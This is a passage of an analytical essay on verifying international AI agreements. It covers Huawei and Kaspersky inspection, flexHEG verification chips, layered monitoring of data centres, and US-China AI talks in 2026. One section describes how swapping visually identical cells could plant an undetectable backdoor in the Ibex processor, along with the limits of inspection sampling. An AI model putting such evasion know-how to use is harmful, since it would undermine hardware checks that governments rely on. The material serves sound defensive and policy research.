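Kaspersky offered its code to customers in all these countries on much the same terms, so differences in openness cannot explain why their decisions varied. Huawei gave Britain more access than any other country. Australia and Brazil had no comparable inspection centre, yet Australia excluded Huawei and Brazil accepted it. A country's relations with the United States, China and Russia, together with the cost of switching suppliers, predict its decision much better than openness does. Removing a base station costs far more than changing an antivirus subscription, which helps explain why Germany took years to act on Huawei.

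The same equipment poses different risks in different countries, because a Chinese order to disrupt networks is more likely to target an American ally than Brazil. The split therefore does not show that the refusing countries were prejudiced. But some of the hostility went beyond the evidence. In 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution describing Kaspersky's software as confirmed to be malicious, and the following year the European Commission said it had no evidence of any problem with the company's products.

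### What inspection achieved

Britain benefited from the Banbury centre. Phone companies learned of hundreds of flaws and could protect themselves, and Huawei repaired products that it might otherwise have left alone. The NCSC also understood the equipment well enough to say that it could tell Huawei how to fix it in an emergency. Inspection helped Huawei keep selling to a close American ally for ten years. This supports the transparency argument, though Britain also controlled the inspectors and had few other suppliers.

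Huawei gained less from openness. The published list of its failings became one of the best arguments against the company, while Ericsson and Nokia had no British centre reading their code and publishing what it found. Their software may well have been better, but outsiders could not compare it with Huawei's on equal terms. Other companies might conclude that refusing inspection was sensible. British officials expected a new telecoms security law to raise standards for every supplier, which would make openness less of a disadvantage if inspectors applied the law evenly.

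Britain's refusal of Huawei in 2020 was largely rational. The government had accepted the company for ten years despite knowing where it came from, and changed its position after an event that damaged its ability to check new equipment, though politics probably decided how far the refusal went. The American ban on Kaspersky is harder to judge, because Washington published no proof of misuse and rejected outside verification. It was still a defensible precaution, because the software had so much access and customers could easily replace it.

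A Chinese official could apply the Commerce Department's reasoning about Kaspersky to Nvidia with few changes, since Nvidia also signs its own updates and answers to a rival government. Beijing had less technical evidence when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025 than Britain had about Huawei, but its underlying worry was the same. American companies can fight government orders in court, which is a real difference from Russia or China. However, a Chinese customer would not be a party to the case and, if the order was secret, might never learn about the case.

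## Proposals for an openly designed verification chip

The US government banned Kaspersky because of what the Russian government might order the company to do, and inspecting its code could not remove that worry. Some researchers want to build a verification device that no single government or company could control. The best-known proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-resistant unit that would enclose an AI chip and report on what the chip does.

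ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the main account of the idea, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025). They propose a device whose design anyone can examine. It would inspect both sides and announce only whether each was complying. A neutral referee could do the same job, but they write that it would be extremely hard to find one that every major power trusts.

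### What a flexHEG contains

The design has two main parts. A *secure enclosure* holds the AI chip and its memory. Inside it, a small computer called the *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can see the data and instructions going in and out. To check a limit on AI training, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The guarantee processor on each chip records the chip's work.
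2. It signs the record with a private key that never leaves the enclosure.
3. The guarantee processors exchange encrypted records and add them up.
4. Together they issue one signed statement, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train.

The other government learns that the limit held, but not the exact total or anything about the model. (Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar aim, since they want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works.)

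If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit wipes the private key so that the device can no longer sign credible reports. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The same hardware could support other agreements. It could confirm roughly where a chip is, or show that a model had passed a safety test without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. It could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices. It could not detect intentions, because a chip that searches a program for security holes runs the same computation whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

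### Reporting and enforcing

A flexHEG could only report, or it could also enforce. An enforcing version might stop a training run that exceeded the agreed limit, or block large jobs without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues see an advantage in enforcement, because even a powerful state could not easily abandon the agreement overnight. The state could still leave gradually by making chips without the device.

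They argue that a verification-only version would give governments no new coercive power and might be enough to keep an agreement stable. In their simple game-theoretic model, states keep to an agreement if cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is not worth much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

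A rough calculation, simpler than their model, shows how these numbers fit together. Let the existing balance be worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as complying. If quicker detection cuts the cheat's chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth only 0.81. But a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would value cheating at about 1.11, so good monitoring may not hold an agreement together if one side thinks the danger is exaggerated.

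The distinction between reporting and enforcing is less clear in practice, because the device needs security updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months, and would otherwise block the AI chip from operating. In effect, whoever signs the updates would control the chip's licence to operate.

### Why the designers want it open

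The guarantee processor would have access to nearly everything an AI chip does, so a hidden channel in it would be very useful to a spy. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design to be open source, and they suggest building on OpenTitan and Caliptra, two existing open designs for security chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge that publishing a design may not be enough. They cite suspicions about the NSA's role in DES and Dual EC as evidence that a designer can hide a weakness in a published design. Governments could review an existing design and demand a reason for every choice in it, or their engineers could design a new one together. A joint design would make it much harder to withhold a full explanation, as the NSA did for Simon and Speck, because each side would hear the argument for every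 component before accepting it.

### Six layers of verification

A flexHEG would be only one part of a wider system. In a working paper led by RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what a country does with thousands of AI chips:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the chip's supplier |
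| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, which should match the declared work | Analysts need a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
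| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues count flexHEGs among the network taps, because the guarantee processor works on the data passing between chips. They think that any one layer could verify compliance if fully built, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real chance of missing a violation would be higher. The layers that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones will probably be easy to evade until engineers have done much more work.

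Baker and colleagues also advise caution about any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This advice applies mainly to devices inside the chip or in the path of its data, since a power meter cannot stop a chip from running.

### From the specification to the installed unit

China or the United States would have to check a long chain before it could trust a flexHEG in the other's data centre. British examiners spent years trying to match Huawei's source code to its running software, and hardware adds several more steps:

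| Link | What publication lets a rival check | What needs physical inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which functions the device should have, including any way to stop the chip | Nothing |
| Circuit description, the code that defines the chip's logic | Whether the logic does what the specification requires and nothing else | Nothing |
| Layout, the pattern of shapes the factory will print | Whether the shapes match the circuit | Nothing, if the factory discloses its standard components |
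| Fabricated chip | What the chip should look like | Whether it does, which means taking samples apart |
| Installed unit | How the enclosure should be built and respond to tampering | Whether it surrounds the right chip and no cable bypasses it |
| Keys | How the device should create and protect its key | Whether anyone copied the key at the factory |
| Updates | What each new version does, and whether the signed file came from the published code | Whether the device runs that version, if its own report cannot be trusted |

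Openness is most useful for the entries at the top of the table, because experts in Beijing and Washington can analyse the same files without travelling. Aarne and Petrie expect the firmware and the processor's logic to be easier to verify after the fact than the enclosure. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a circuit meets its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist determined attackers with a laboratory.

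A factory can also insert malicious circuits, known as hardware Trojans, into a chip whose original layout contains none. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7-nanometre chip designs in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect their layouts while three experts looked for ways to insert Trojans. Even the most carefully optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

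### Comparing chips with their design files

Checking the fabricated chip destroys it. An examiner removes material from the back, photographs the exposed circuits with an electron microscope and uses software to compare the pictures with the layout.

In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label in nanometres (a smaller number means a newer, denser chip). They swapped a few *cells*, the standard building blocks of a circuit, in the design files, so that the files and the chips no longer matched. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures with a new method:

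| Chip generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found by the 2026 method | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The samples are small, but the drop at 28 nm is worrying because 28 nm is the newest of the four generations. The 2026 method looks like a solution because it found all the swaps, but it also raised thousands of false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

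However, the swaps in the 2023 test were not chosen to be hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues asked what a more careful attacker could do, and found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look the same or nearly the same in the pictures. Many of these pairs are opposites. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. The 28 nm chip had five pairs that the new method could not tell apart.

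They then showed, on paper, how to put a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. The backdoor would not have appeared in the published circuit description, and an examiner comparing pictures of the chip with the layout would probably have passed it.

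The defence adds little overhead if designers plan for it. Excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs increased the 28 nm design's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. A jointly designed guarantee processor could exclude these cells from the start, whereas a chip a company has already designed might need a new layout.

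The defence works only against an attacker limited to swapping cells. A factory could also change the impurities that make a transistor work, and doing so need not change any visible shape. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence is feasible against an attacker with essentially unlimited control. Under an agreement between rival states, the factory may belong to the country under suspicion, so photographs of finished chips could not replace inspectors in the factory.

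They also expect lookalike cells to become more common as chips shrink, and the leading AI chips are several generations beyond 28 nm. The guarantee processor could be a separate chip made on an older production line, which would make it easier to inspect. But it might then be too slow to keep up with the AI chip's data, so the designers would have to choose between speed and ease of inspection.

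### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors cannot dismantle every chip, so they would take a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 gives

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. This hardly depends on whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But the sample has to grow as the cheating becomes rarer. If one chip in a thousand is altered, 300 inspections have only about a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

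Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of cheating. A government trying to hide a large training run would need to alter many chips, and sampling should catch it. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a government trying to steal a powerful model might need only one compromised device, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. They suggest testing about one device in a thousand. At that rate, if 1,000 devices had been altered, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

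The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they missed half of them at random, the 95% would fall to 78%. If the factory had made the same invisible swap in every altered chip, inspectors would miss it every time, however large the sample.

The inspectors must also choose for themselves which chips to inspect, after production. Aarne and Petrie would go further by sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing laboratories and giving each customer a random mix of devices. A conspirator at the factory then could not steer an altered batch to a particular data centre.

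### Who could change the device after installation

Even a perfect inspection would not settle who controls the device afterwards. That depends on two kinds of key. Each device signs its reports with its own private key, which it should generate internally so that the factory never holds a copy. The other kind authorises updates, and a government that held it alone could rewrite the device's rules.

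The simplest remedy is to require both governments to sign each update. Each would check the update against the published source code and sign it with its own key. The device would install only updates carrying both signatures.

The governments could instead split a single key between them. In RSA, a common signature system, the signer raises a message to a secret power, divides by a public number and keeps the remainder. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but suppose the secret power is 7, the public number is 33 and the message is 2. Then 2⁷ = 128, and dividing by 33 leaves 29, which is the signature. If Washington holds 3 and Beijing holds 4, they can calculate 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16 separately. Multiplying the results gives 128 and the same signature, because 3 + 4 = 7. Neither needs to know the other's number. The governments would have to create the shares together, since anyone who made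 the whole key before splitting it could keep a copy.

Both arrangements prevent secret changes, but they also give each government a veto. That veto becomes a kill switch if the device stops the chip when an update is overdue. The device could instead keep running under the last agreed rules, or under a minimum set that nobody can withdraw. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback and liken it to a bill of rights. But a government could then block the repair of a flaw it was secretly exploiting. This is a real drawback, though probably a smaller one than giving a rival the power to halt a national computing industry.

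The most reliable protection is to leave out the shutdown function. A guarantee processor could read the data without any connection that could interrupt it, and an examiner could confirm this from the circuit description and sampled chips. If the device reported a violation, governments would have to decide what to do, as they do after a suspicious seismic signal. An agreement without automatic enforcement would be easier to break, but a government that feared a kill switch would have less reason to refuse it.

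Governments that could not agree on a single trusted processor could each supply one. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which data passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A secret flaw in one processor would show up as a mismatch. But a bloc that could change its own processor's output on command would have a kill switch. A safer design would respond to a mismatch with an inspection while the chip kept running.

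Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other could not open. They do not recommend the same swap for guarantee processors, because one bloc could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other's chips.

### Adapting export-control features or starting outside the chip

Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which flexHEGs begin without a treaty, with the early versions funded by American export controls and demand for better security. The US government would require hardware protections in data centres abroad, companies would fix the flaws that turned up, and an international body would later take over and open the design to experts from rival countries. They recommend that policymakers make location checks part of export controls, along with tamper responses that could "brick" a chip if a foreign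 government seized it.

This path is practical, because companies will pay for security features they need anyway. But it would give the flexHEG the same political origin as the mechanisms Beijing already distrusts, and it would depend on American policy staying the same. The flexHEG proposal, published in April 2025, cited the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rules as an example of the expected demand. A month later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce those rules.

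Adapted designs also have engineering weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie say that chip companies rush products to market and design security features to resist commercial threats rather than government attacks. The features may also depend on the maker's proprietary systems, which other manufacturers could not easily copy. Publishing part of a system still leaves its maker in control of the rest. Nvidia, for example, made its open-source tracking software compulsory for some customers.

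Engineers could instead start with a device outside the chip. A simple tap on a fibre-optic cable splits off some of the light and sends a copy of the data to a recorder. The tap cannot send commands to the chip. The host could examine it before installation and watch the inspectors connect it. Because the data might include the model itself, inspectors would have to analyse the copy in a computer cluster that both governments guarded.

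Power meters reveal less. They help with what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7,200,000

Suppose inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and can account for 6.8 million chip-hours, leaving 400,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run needed at least a million, the data centre could not have completed one that month. At that rate, though, the unexplained hours would reach 1.2 million in three months, enough for a run. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total, as nuclear inspectors do with missing material, and combine the totals from several sites, because one training run can be spread across them.

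Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out short pieces of text. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for answering questions but too slow for training a large model with other groups. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling regularly but would not need to see any code.

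Low-tech methods are available sooner. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. On-chip location checks would spare the host these visits, provided the chips' private keys stayed secret.

Taps, meters and visits seem the better starting point for the United States and China because they do not depend on a rival's chip maker or firmware keys and are designed for verification from the start. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margin of error, so the governments might add a jointly designed guarantee processor later. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEGs could be designed and tested in less than two years, then retrofitted to existing hardware.

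### Why Chinese chips would need the same devices

The United States would learn little about China from devices on Nvidia chips, because Nvidia now sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres and Huawei's shipments are growing. An agreement limited to American hardware would cover America's data centres, the chips China bought earlier and any smuggled in, but not China's newest domestic systems.

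Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. That may hold for most of the world, but the controls have also given China, whose participation matters most, a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

Chinese chips would therefore need devices that meet the same specification. Chinese firms could make them, just as Nationz makes security modules to an international standard, but Washington would want to inspect the factories and take samples apart. China would ask for the same access to the factories that supply American data centres. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, where Chinese inspectors would be especially controversial.

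Both countries also own many chips without such a device. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. The governments would have to agree on which chips are powerful enough to be covered, and either replace the older ones or monitor them externally. Another advantage of taps and power meters is that they work with any manufacturer's chips, which would make this much easier.

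### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

The US and Chinese governments began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that the next exchange would take place by November. The governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's account is almost identical, except that it says "AI" where the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

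On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Sharing testing methods could help prepare for verification, but it would not let either government confirm the other's results.

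Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though VOA reported that no written statement included this. None of these accounts mentions verifying chips or inspecting data centres.

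The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the United States and China to discuss comprehensive AI governance, and thought a system for reporting incidents was more likely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that to set one up, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to tell each other about.

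The chip dispute was getting worse at the same time. Washington announced its new licensing rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An agreement that put foreign inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position, no matter who designed the inspectors' equipment.
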